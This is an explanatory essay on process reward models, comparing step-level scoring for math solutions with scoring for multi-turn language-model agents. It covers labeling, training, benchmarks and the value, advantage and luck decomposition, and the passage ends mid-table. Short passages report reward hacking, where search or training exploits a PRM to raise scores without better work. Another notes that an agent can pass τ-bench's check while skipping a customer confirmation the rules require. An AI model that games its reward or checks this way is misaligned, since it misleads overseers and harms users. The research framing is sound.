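# Process reward models for language model agents compared with math reasoning

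## What is a process reward model, and what did it achieve in math?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to another model's work. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or for reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and shifts towards whatever earned a high score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished attempt, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately. Researchers developed PRMs on written solutions to math problems, where a step is a line or a short paragraph, and most of the work has stayed close to math. *PRO-Step* (September 2026), a paper on models that look up documents while they reason, still described PRM research as concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

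Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the difference as two functions. For a problem *p* and a solution with steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, an outcome reward model computes a single number, R(*p*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). A PRM computes a score for each step *i*, *r*ᵢ = R(*p*, *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ). Each step's score depends only on the problem and the steps up to and including that one, so a PRM can score an unfinished solution.

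### One solution, scored both ways

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling tool with roughly this problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a model writes the following solution, which is invented for illustration, as are its scores.

| Step | What the model writes | Step score |
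| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Let the numerator be x. | 0.99 |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.98 |
| 4 | Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 0.97 |
| 5 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.05 |
| 6 | So x = 7. | 0.06 |

An outcome reward model might give the whole solution a score of 0.08. That low score is appropriate because the solution is wrong, but only the step scores locate the mistake in step 5, where the model forgot to multiply the 7 by 2. Step 6, however, follows correctly from step 5 and is wrong only because step 5 is.

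Now suppose the model makes two mistakes. In step 5 it writes 5x = 6x + 14, which gives x = −14, and in the last line it drops the minus sign and gets the right answer, 14. A program that checks only the answer will mark this solution correct, and an outcome reward model trained on such marks will learn to score solutions like this highly. A person who reads line by line will notice the mistakes.

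### Human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison, found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer accuracy, with outcome feedback requiring less labeling. Process labels, or something that approximates them, helped when the reasoning also had to be right.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran the comparison again with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of high-school competition problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and human labelers marked each line positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct and move the solution forward, while an acceptable step that made no progress was neutral. Labelers saw the final answer but no reference solution, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative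 step. After filtering, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI released this dataset as PRM800K, and much later work builds on it.

The team mostly showed labelers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Only 14% of the labeled solutions reach the correct answer, though 73% of the individual steps are correct. In a smaller experiment, the team estimated that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many labels as this kind of selection to get the same result.

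Lightman and colleagues ran their main test on 500 held-out MATH problems. The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each problem, a reward model picked one, and a program checked its answer. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the outcome reward model did so for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer, without a reward model, solved 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidate solutions.

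The team acknowledges a weakness in this comparison: the two reward models learned from different data, and the outcome model's training set was about ten times larger. They therefore ran a second comparison with small models, using the large PRM in place of human labelers and varying only the kind of label. Process labels produced better reward models at every dataset size. The PRM also kept its advantage when the subject changed modestly. On a set of recent AP exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and AMC math contests, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model.

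"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the advantage of step labels to credit assignment, which means deciding which steps of an attempt deserve credit or blame for its result. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so a label that only marks the solution as wrong carries little information, and the reward model has to work out where the error is. A step label gives that location. This seems to me the right explanation for the small-scale result, where only the labels differed.

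### Labels without annotators

Labels on this scale are expensive, and the people who write them must be able to follow competition math. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced these people with sampling. To label a step, it had a language model, the "completer", finish the solution N times from the end of that step. A program can then check each final answer against the correct one in the dataset. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise.

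In the fraction problem, perhaps seven of eight continuations from step 4 reach 14. The soft label is then 7/8, or 0.875, and the hard label is 1. From the faulty step 5, perhaps one continuation in eight corrects the error and reaches 14. The soft label drops to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, the same as for a correct step.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems (grade-school word problems) and 270,000 to MATH problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model to write eight continuations from each step. They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand as a check. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four continuations per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. More continuations made the match worse, which Wang and colleagues attributed to wrong steps from which the model still reached the right answer.

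The resulting PRM beat outcome scoring on both datasets, but by quite different margins. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each method picks from many solutions.

| Source, problems and solution writer | Candidates | Most common answer | Outcome model | PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightman and colleagues, MATH, GPT-4 | 1,860 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, MATH, LLaMA2-70B | 256 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
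| Wang and colleagues, MATH, DeepSeek-67B | 256 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K, LLaMA2-70B | 256 | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K, DeepSeek-67B | 256 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |

On GSM8K, process reward models gain about a point over outcome scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because grade-school solutions are short, so an outcome model can score them fairly accurately. If so, step scores should matter more as attempts get longer, which is one reason to hope they will help agents.

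Even within math, a PRM may not carry over well from one model's solutions to another's. On MATH, Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels trained a better PRM than the human labels in PRM800K. They had four times as much data, but they also point out that the PRM800K solutions came from GPT-4, while their PRM had to score solutions by LLaMA models. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that even picking the top-scored solution from Google's PaLM 2 exploited the weaknesses of a PRM trained on PRM800K. They suspected that the cause was the difference between GPT-4's and PaLM 2's solutions, and switched to labels from sampled continuations of PaLM 2's own solutions.

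Sampling also changes what the label means. A human labeler judges whether a step is correct, whereas the share of successful continuations measures how likely a particular model is to succeed from that step. In reinforcement learning, this probability is called the value, and the model that produces the steps is called the policy. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, point out that the two labels can disagree because a policy may recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the name "process reward model" for models trained on either kind of label, so long as each step has one.

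That training is the same wherever the labels come from. For a solution with K steps, the PRM minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

where *y*ᵢ is the label of step *i* and *r*ᵢ is the PRM's score for it, between 0 and 1. With labels of 0 and 1, only one of the two terms counts for any step. A correct step with a score of 0.97 adds about 0.03 to the loss. A wrong step with the same score adds about 3.5, so confident mistakes dominate. With a soft label of 0.125 the loss is lowest when the score is exactly 0.125. An outcome reward model can use the same formula with a single label for the whole solution.

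### What a step score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N, the policy writes N solutions, the reward model scores them, and the one with the highest score is selected. All the percentages in the table for reward models come from this procedure or a close variant of it. A PRM scores each step, so the step scores have to be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if one treats the scores as independent probabilities. Wang and colleagues took the lowest score, and Snell and colleagues took the last. The choice matters more for long solutions. If thirty steps each score 0.98, the product is about 0.55, while the lowest score is still 0.98.

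A step score can also steer the writing while it is still going on. Beam search, as Snell and colleagues ran it, works like this with a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4:

1. The policy writes 16 candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best 4.
3. From each of these the policy writes 4 versions of the next step, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. Scoring and pruning repeat until the solutions end or the search reaches 40 rounds.

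On MATH, beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the budget was small. With larger budgets, up to 256 solutions, its lead shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-N. Beam search helped consistently on problems that the policy found moderately hard, but on easy ones it did worse as the budget rose. Neither method made much progress on the hardest problems. Snell and colleagues attribute beam search's declines to exploitation of the PRM, in which search finds solutions that the PRM mistakenly scores highly. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. A method that looked several steps ahead before scoring a candidate did worse than the simpler methods with the same budget.

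The remaining use is as a reward in training. The common method here is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy makes several attempts at one problem, each attempt gets a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of four attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each failed attempt gets −1. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. In this basic version, every word of an attempt gets the same advantage. If the faulty fraction solution were one of the failed attempts, training would penalize its four correct steps as much as step 5.

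*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of the algorithm with step rewards. A PRM scores every step of every attempt, the algorithm normalises all these scores together, and each word receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. A step is therefore rewarded or penalised for the steps that follow it, but not for those before it.

The evidence for step rewards is weaker in training than in selection. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO, an older algorithm, giving a reward after each step, and saw small gains. Accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using a reward from an outcome model. On GSM8K it rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8%. Liu and colleagues reviewed the later literature and concluded that PRMs often beat outcome models at selection and search on multi-step problems, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning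 is less clear and outcome rewards sometimes work better. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on step-level training signals for GRPO, warns against using a PRM as the main reward because of the risk of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better.

### ProcessBench

Best-of-N tests a PRM only indirectly, since a PRM can pick the right solution without locating the errors in the others. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error location directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two olympiad-level datasets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the model under test must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Later errors do not count, because a valid deduction from a false line is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, as with step 6 in the fraction example.

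*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that a PRM scores below 0.5 as the PRM's answer for where the error is, and treats the solution as correct if no step scores that low. The benchmark computes accuracy separately on flawed and correct solutions, and reports the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, called F1. A PRM that never finds an error would get 100% on the correct solutions, 0% on the flawed ones, and an F1 of 0.

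Among solutions with a correct final answer, the benchmark's human annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of correct reasoning when the problem is harder. The annotators also become less reliable as problems get harder. Although they had doctoral-level training in mathematics and a reference solution, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three out of five annotators could agree. Whether a step is correct is easier to settle in math than in most fields, but it is not always obvious.

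The PRMs of 2024 did poorly on ProcessBench. On the harder problems they scored below general language models prompted to critique the solution, and below a PRM that Zheng and colleagues had trained on PRM800K. (Scores have risen a lot since: Xie and colleagues list an average F1 of 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's model and 73.5 for a later PRM from the Qwen team.) PRM800K's advantage on ProcessBench seems to conflict with the finding that Math-Shepherd's automatic labels beat PRM800K at selection. The base models differ, so the comparison is not clean, but the tests also differ, because selection depends on predicting which solutions will reach the right answer and ProcessBench on finding the step that is wrong.

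### From solutions to agents

An agent is a language model that acts over several turns in an environment, such as a website, a file system or a company's booking software, and reads the result of each action. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent looks up the booking, and the software returns the flight and the fare. It searches for Thursday flights and finds one with a single free seat. It cancels the Tuesday booking and then tries to book the Thursday flight, but the seat has gone.

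A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including every action and response, and the natural step to score is one turn. An outcome reward model would correctly give this trajectory a low score. A PRM would have to score the third turn, the cancellation, which was a valid command and part of what the customer wanted. With better luck, it would have done no harm.

Five test environments come up again and again in research on agents:

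- **ALFWorld** is a simulated house in text form, where the agent types commands to carry out chores such as putting a clean mug on a shelf.
- **WebShop** is a simulated online shop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written request.
- **GAIA** asks questions with short, checkable answers that take web browsing, file reading and other tools to find.
- **BFCL**, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right software functions with the right arguments, in some tasks over several turns.
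- **τ²-bench** puts the agent in customer service, where it must follow company rules while a simulated customer talks to it and can sometimes change things too.

In all five, a program can check the result in some way, so outcome scores are available, much as in math. Step scores are harder to get. Lightman and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how broadly their results would hold outside math. Three years later, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the main reason for doubt, which is that a single action, unlike a line of mathematics, is not clearly right or wrong, and its correctness has to be estimated from how the attempt turns out. Does scoring each step still help when the steps are actions that nobody can judge just by reading them?

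## What changes when a step is an action that alters the environment?

When a model adds a line to a math solution, nothing changes except the text. *Attention as a Compass* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, expresses this as

$$s_{k+1} = [s_k, a_k]$$

The state *s*ₖ is the problem plus all the steps so far, the action *a*ₖ is the next step, and the brackets mean that the two texts are joined. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes math the same way and calls its dynamics deterministic, because the state and the action together determine the next state.

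An agent finds out what its action did only when the environment responds. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, treats a whole turn as one action, made up of the model's reasoning and the command it issues. The state is the history of everything the agent has done and read. In the same notation,

$$s_{t+1} = [s_t, a_t, o_{t+1}], \qquad o_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

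The observation *o*ₜ₊₁ is what the environment returns, such as a web page or an error message, and *P* gives the probability of each possible response. The agent does not know *P*. Choudhury identifies this as the difference from math, where transitions are deterministic and known. Within a turn, an agent's text still grows word by word, as in math. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that randomness enters at the end of the turn, when a tool or a user replies.

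*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combines a database of orders or flights with a simulated customer. The database responds to each command through an ordinary Python function, so the same command on the same data always has the same result. The customer is a language model whose replies vary from run to run. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts at a task averaged only about 25%. Some of that variation comes from the agent's own sampling. In the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), if the agent asks a customer without mobile data to check for airplane mode, the next state depends on what the customer then does with the phone.

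An action can also rule out later ones. A wrong line of algebra is easy to strike out, but in τ-bench's shop, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, which is the return. If the agent starts with the exchange, the task can no longer succeed, even though the command is valid and the customer asked for it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent trajectories with human step labels, gives wrong emails and deleted files as typical cases of such irreversible damage.

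### Value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to say how good an action is when its result is uncertain. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no reward along the way. For a policy π:

- The **value** V(*s*) is the probability of success if π continues from state *s*.
- The **action value** Q(*s*, *a*) is the probability of success if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and π continues after that.
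- The **advantage** A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*) is how much better *a* is than what π does on average in *s*.

Two identities connect V and Q:

$$V(s_t)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a), \qquad Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\right]$$

V averages over the agent's own choices, while Q averages over the possible responses to one choice.

Suppose the previous section's airline agent, which finds one Thursday seat left, succeeds 80% of the time if it books that seat before cancelling the Tuesday flight. If it cancels first, half the time someone else takes the seat and the attempt fails. Otherwise it still succeeds 80% of the time, so cancelling first has Q = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A policy that books first three times out of four has V = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The advantage, Q − V, is therefore +0.1 for booking first and −0.3 for cancelling first.

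The advantage of −0.3 is the same whether or not the seat is lost, so one can call the cancellation a poor choice before seeing the result. But the advantage depends on the policy as well as the action. A policy that always cancels first has V = 0.4, so the same cancellation has an advantage of 0 under that policy.

### Correctness, probability of success and progress

A step score can measure whether the step is correct, how likely the attempt is to succeed after the step (Q), or how much the step changed that likelihood, which Setlur and colleagues call progress. Human labelers judge correctness, while Q is estimated from sampled continuations.

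Even in math, it matters whether a model judges the current step or predicts eventual success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call only the first kind a PRM and call the second a value model. They trained models of the same size on different labels, then tested each on picking the best of eight solutions, with scores averaged over seven math benchmarks, and on finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench.

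| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model judging correctness | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three rows differ little in selection, where taking the most common answer did slightly better than all of them, at 66.2%, but they differ greatly in error location. The human labels come from a different set of solutions, but the other two rows use the same solutions, so the difference between those two comes from the kind of label. An estimate of Q is a poor substitute for a judgement of correctness when the aim is to find mistakes.

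For agents, most of this literature has nevertheless moved away from judging steps by correctness. Choudhury defines a PRM as an estimate of Q. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) also train their PRM to predict Q, because actions are rarely clearly right or wrong. Choudhury uses the name AgentPRM too, but for a different model. Four cases with invented probabilities show the difficulty.

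| Action | Correct? | V before | Q | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks the wrong link, with a back button available | No | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Leaves the page to log in before posting a comment | Yes, but it leads away from the page | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Runs a sensible search that finds nothing | Unclear | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| Emails a customer's details to the wrong person | No | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

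Clicking the wrong link and sending the wrong email are both incorrect steps, but the click uses up a couple of turns, while the email can't be undone. Even two wrong clicks of the same kind, which would get the same correctness label, can have different consequences. Xi and colleagues limit each attempt in WebShop, a simulated online shop, to six rounds. Searching, opening a product, choosing one option and buying takes four. An agent that opens a description page by mistake can go back and still finish in six, but if it makes the same kind of mistake again, it won't have enough rounds left to buy anything.

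Xi and colleagues use the login page to argue that a score should include progress as well as the probability of success. The example does not quite support this, because an accurate Q would already be high for logging in. Q measures eventual success, not distance from the target page. The example does rule out any score based on how close the agent currently looks to its goal.

The empty search has no real counterpart in the math problems of the previous section, where the problem statement contains all the information the solver needs. An agent often has to act to find out what it is dealing with. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a shop where an agent may have to compare products, go back and search again. Fan and colleagues label reasonable steps that lead nowhere as neutral, such as opening a valid address that returns a 404 error. The +0.02 in the table is for the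 decision to search, before it was known that the search would find nothing. Q includes the value of information only to the extent that the policy goes on to use it.

All these probabilities depend on what counts as success. τ-bench compares the final database with the intended one and checks the agent's replies for required facts. The τ-bench team acknowledge that an agent can pass this check after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's rules forbid. The missing confirmation does not lower Q, and neither would the misdirected email if the check covered only the database. A person who judges each step against the rules would catch both, so correctness remains useful when the final check does not cover all the rules an agent must follow.

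### The case for progress

Setlur and colleagues use an example from beam search on math to argue for scoring steps by progress. Two unfinished solutions are in the beam, one much more promising than the other. A step added to the promising one lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and a step added to the other raises its chance by 0.20. A search that ranks by Q can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one, because Q mixes the quality of the step with the promise of the state it started from. For agents, Oh and colleagues likewise argue that an advantage lets one compare actions taken in easy and hard situations.

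The measured progress of a step depends on which policy continues from it. As the airline example showed, a policy's habitual mistake has an advantage of 0 under that policy. Setlur and colleagues also show that adding a policy's own advantages as rewards in reinforcement learning gives the same update as using only the outcome. They instead measure progress under a different policy, the "prover". A prover doesn't help distinguish good steps from bad if it is so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds. With well-chosen provers, beam search on math was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome model to pick among finished solutions.

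A strong prover should be less of a problem when an agent's mistake is irreversible. The prover can recover from a wrong click, so the click will score close to 0, but it cannot recall an email that has been sent.

The evidence that agents need relative scores is mixed so far. Choudhury trained one PRM to predict Q and another to rank actions taken in the same state, and the policies trained with them did about equally well in ALFWorld, the simulated house. The ranking model had less data because it could use only states that the agent had visited more than once. Xi and colleagues found that removing the progress term from their training objective worsened results on their agent tasks.

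### When progress includes luck

Xi and colleagues define progress as the advantage, but compute it as the difference between the action values of two consecutive turns. This difference equals the advantage only under a condition that math reasoning meets but most agent tasks do not.

Write Vₜ for V(*s*ₜ) and Qₜ for Q(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). By the second identity above, Qₜ₋₁ is the average of Vₜ over all the states that the previous action might have led to. If it could have led to only one state, there is nothing to average, and Vₜ = Qₜ₋₁. Substituting this into the definition of the advantage gives

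$$A_t = Q_t - V_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$$

This always holds in math, where writing a line leads to exactly one state. If the previous action could have led to several states, Vₜ and Qₜ₋₁ will usually differ. Adding and subtracting Vₜ then gives

$$Q_t - Q_{t-1} = \underbrace{(Q_t - V_t)}_{\text{advantage}} + \underbrace{(V_t - Q_{t-1})}_{\text{luck}}$$

The luck term is how much better or worse the environment's response to the previous action was than expected. It averages to zero over the possible responses but can be large in any one trajectory.

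*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives this decomposition for reinforcement learning in general. In its example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. They chose equally good numbers, so the difference in their results is due only to luck. Over a whole attempt, the result equals the starting value, plus the advantages of all the actions, plus the luck of all the transitions.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a refund. Half of such customers have refundable tickets, and the agent succeeds with these customers 90% of the time. It succeeds with the others 30% of the time, because it has to refuse the refund and still find an alternative the rules allow. Opening the booking record therefore has Q = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

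The record shows a non-refundable ticket, and V falls to 0.3. The best next action is to explain the fare rules and offer the permitted alternatives. The policy always does this, so the action has Q = 0.3 and an advantage of 0, but its progress score is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The table also includes what could have happened with a refundable ticket, including a mistake so rare that it hardly affects V.

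| Ticket | Next action | V | Q | Advantage | Luck | Progress score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-refundable | Explains the rules, offers alternatives | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Refundable | Issues the refund | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Refundable | Gives the customer wrong instructions | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

By progress score, giving one customer wrong instructions is better than handling the other as well as possible.

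τ-bench contains a close relative of this case. A customer wants to change a flight, but has a basic economy booking, which the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead.

### Luck without randomness

The ticket was non-refundable all along, and the same lookup would have returned the same record every time. The luck comes from what the agent did not know, because V and Q average over everything that is possible given the agent's history. Before the lookup, that history was consistent with both a refundable and a non-refundable ticket.

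*Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) studies problems of this type, in which actions and observations follow fixed rules but the starting state is unknown. One example is Mastermind, where a player guesses a secret word and learns after each guess how many letters match. The word never changes and the replies follow a fixed rule, but the player cannot predict them without knowing the word. If the player knew the starting state, every later state would be predictable.

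For progress to equal advantage, the agent's history and action must determine what it reads next, and a deterministic environment does not guarantee this. Xi and colleagues justify their formula by saying that state transitions in their setting are deterministic. This is true of WebShop's software, where each click leads to a fixed page and the same query always returns the same results. But the shop has more than a million products, and an agent that types a query does not know which of them will come up. Xi and colleagues define the state as the interaction history, which includes those results, so the agent cannot be certain of the next state.

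Computing values from a simulator's hidden state is not generally a sound way to remove the luck, because that state does not record what the agent has learned. The hidden state includes the ticket type, so a value computed from it would put the chance of success at 0.3 both before and after the lookup. Baisero and Amato (2021) prove in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that a value computed from the environment's state alone is generally not well defined for an agent that acts on its history. In one of their test tasks, an agent must find the good exit from a set of rooms, and the colour of a beacon shows which exit that is. An agent that has seen the beacon has better prospects than one that has not, even if both are standing in the same place.

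The same problem would arise in customer service. Eight of the fifteen tools in τ-bench's retail domain, and seven of the thirteen in its airline domain, do not write to the database. A scorer given only the database could not distinguish an agent that had looked up the booking from one that had not. It needs the agent's history, even if it also has access to the hidden state.

The harm from the luck term depends on how the score is used. When an agent compares candidate actions in the same state, Qₜ₋₁ is the same for all of them, so ranking by progress, Q or advantage gives the same order. Xi and colleagues' model is also less vulnerable to luck than the derivation suggests, because it predicts Q and uses the difference only in a term of its training loss. That term pushes the change between consecutive predictions towards the change between their labels. If the predictions match the true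 action values, the term is zero whether or not luck was involved.

In reinforcement learning, subtracting an exact Qₜ₋₁ does not bias the update for the current action, because Qₜ₋₁ depends only on what came before that action, but it does make the update noisier than subtracting Vₜ would. Treating a negative difference as a sign that the step was bad is a mistake, because it would blame the agent with the non-refundable ticket for the best available reply. Avoiding this requires an estimate of V after each environment response as well as an estimate of Q for each action, whereas in math a single estimate serves as both.

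## How do people and models label an agent's steps?

The most direct way to label an agent's steps is to read the whole trajectory and judge each one. For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues had people do this for 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, a quarter of them from each of GAIA, BFCL, τ²-bench and HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool call in it, and gets one of three labels:

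- **+1** if it is correct and moves the task forward, for example by calling the right tool or by fixing an earlier mistake.
- **0** if it is reasonable but changes little, such as a restatement of what the agent already knows or a call that times out.
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a company rule or repeats a failed action unchanged.

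The neutral label for an agent's steps has to cover more than the one in PRM800K. It also includes sensible attempts that fail, because an agent often can't know how a tool will respond until it tries.

Fan and colleagues instruct models doing the same task to judge each step only on what the agent could have known by then. Looking up a booking then earns +1 whether or not the ticket turns out to be refundable, so the label leaves out the luck that distorts progress scores. This is harder than it sounds, because the labeller can see the rest of the attempt.

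### How far annotators agree

The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. In pilot studies they often disagreed about steps in the more complex tasks, so Fan and colleagues gave them the official solutions, along with labels from three language models. Two people then labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

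Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most steps are either clearly fine or clearly part of a failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767. Since *p*ₒ = 0.891, *p*ₑ is about 0.53, and the observed agreement is roughly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

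People who see a model's answer first may drift towards it, an effect called anchoring. The final labels match those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators did not simply copy them. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mainly made the work easier. That is plausible, but anchoring may explain some of the five-point gap, since two annotators who lean towards the same suggestions will also agree more with each other. One could separate the two explanations by counting how often the original label matches the models' labels on steps where the groups differ.

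Two models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report that two models agreed on 91% of labels (kappa 0.82) in *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling agent trajectories. This agreement is higher than the human agreement in AgentProcessBench, but the corpus and labels were different. It also does not show that either model's labels were correct.

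Agreement also depends on the kind of step. When frontier models audited the labels in *PRO-Step*, kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller has to decide whether the step adds anything new and useful. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds that automatic verifiers agree with human labels less on the process than on the outcome in all three of its settings.

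### Errors that carry over

After an agent makes a mistake, later steps can be reasonable in themselves but still build on it. Fan and colleagues therefore use an error-propagation rule, which gives −1 to the wrong step and to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task it doesn't affect.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking to the cheapest Thursday flight. The trajectory below is invented.

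| Step | What the agent does | With the rule | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opens the booking | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Searches for Thursday flights, but the search times out | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Searches again and finds flights at $120, $95 and $140 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | Tells the customer that the $120 flight is the cheapest | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | Checks that the $120 flight has a free seat | −1 | +1 |
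| 6 | Gives that flight's correct times and asks for confirmation | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | Updates the customer's phone number, as the customer now asks | +1 | +1 |
| 8 | Notices the $95 flight, apologises and offers it instead | +1 | +1 |

Steps 5 and 6 can reasonably get either label. An agent should check for a seat before offering a flight, but a better agent would have gone back to the price list. Fan and colleagues chose the rule to make such cases less ambiguous and to avoid crediting steps that build on an error. Labels made without the rule are more useful for finding the mistake, because they mark only step 4.

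PRM800K and ProcessBench mostly avoid this choice because their labels stop at the first error. In this example, stopping at step 4 would leave the correction in step 8 unlabeled, and we would want an agent to learn that kind of correction.

Other datasets use different conventions. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers written laboratory protocols, does not automatically label later steps wrong after an early error. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, annotators mark the step that caused a failed attempt, the step where the failure first became visible and the type of error. A PRM can therefore do badly on a benchmark merely because its training labels followed a different convention. In the flight example, a PRM that perfectly reproduced the last column would get two of eight steps wrong under Fan and colleagues' rule.

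### What failed attempts contain

The easiest way to label steps is to use the result of the whole attempt, which marks every step of a successful attempt as good and every step of a failed one as bad. The human labels in AgentProcessBench show how often this would be wrong. The table gives the percentage of steps with each label.

| Tasks | Result | Correct (+1) | Neutral (0) | Incorrect (−1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
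| HotpotQA | Failed | 25.5 | 9.9 | 64.6 |
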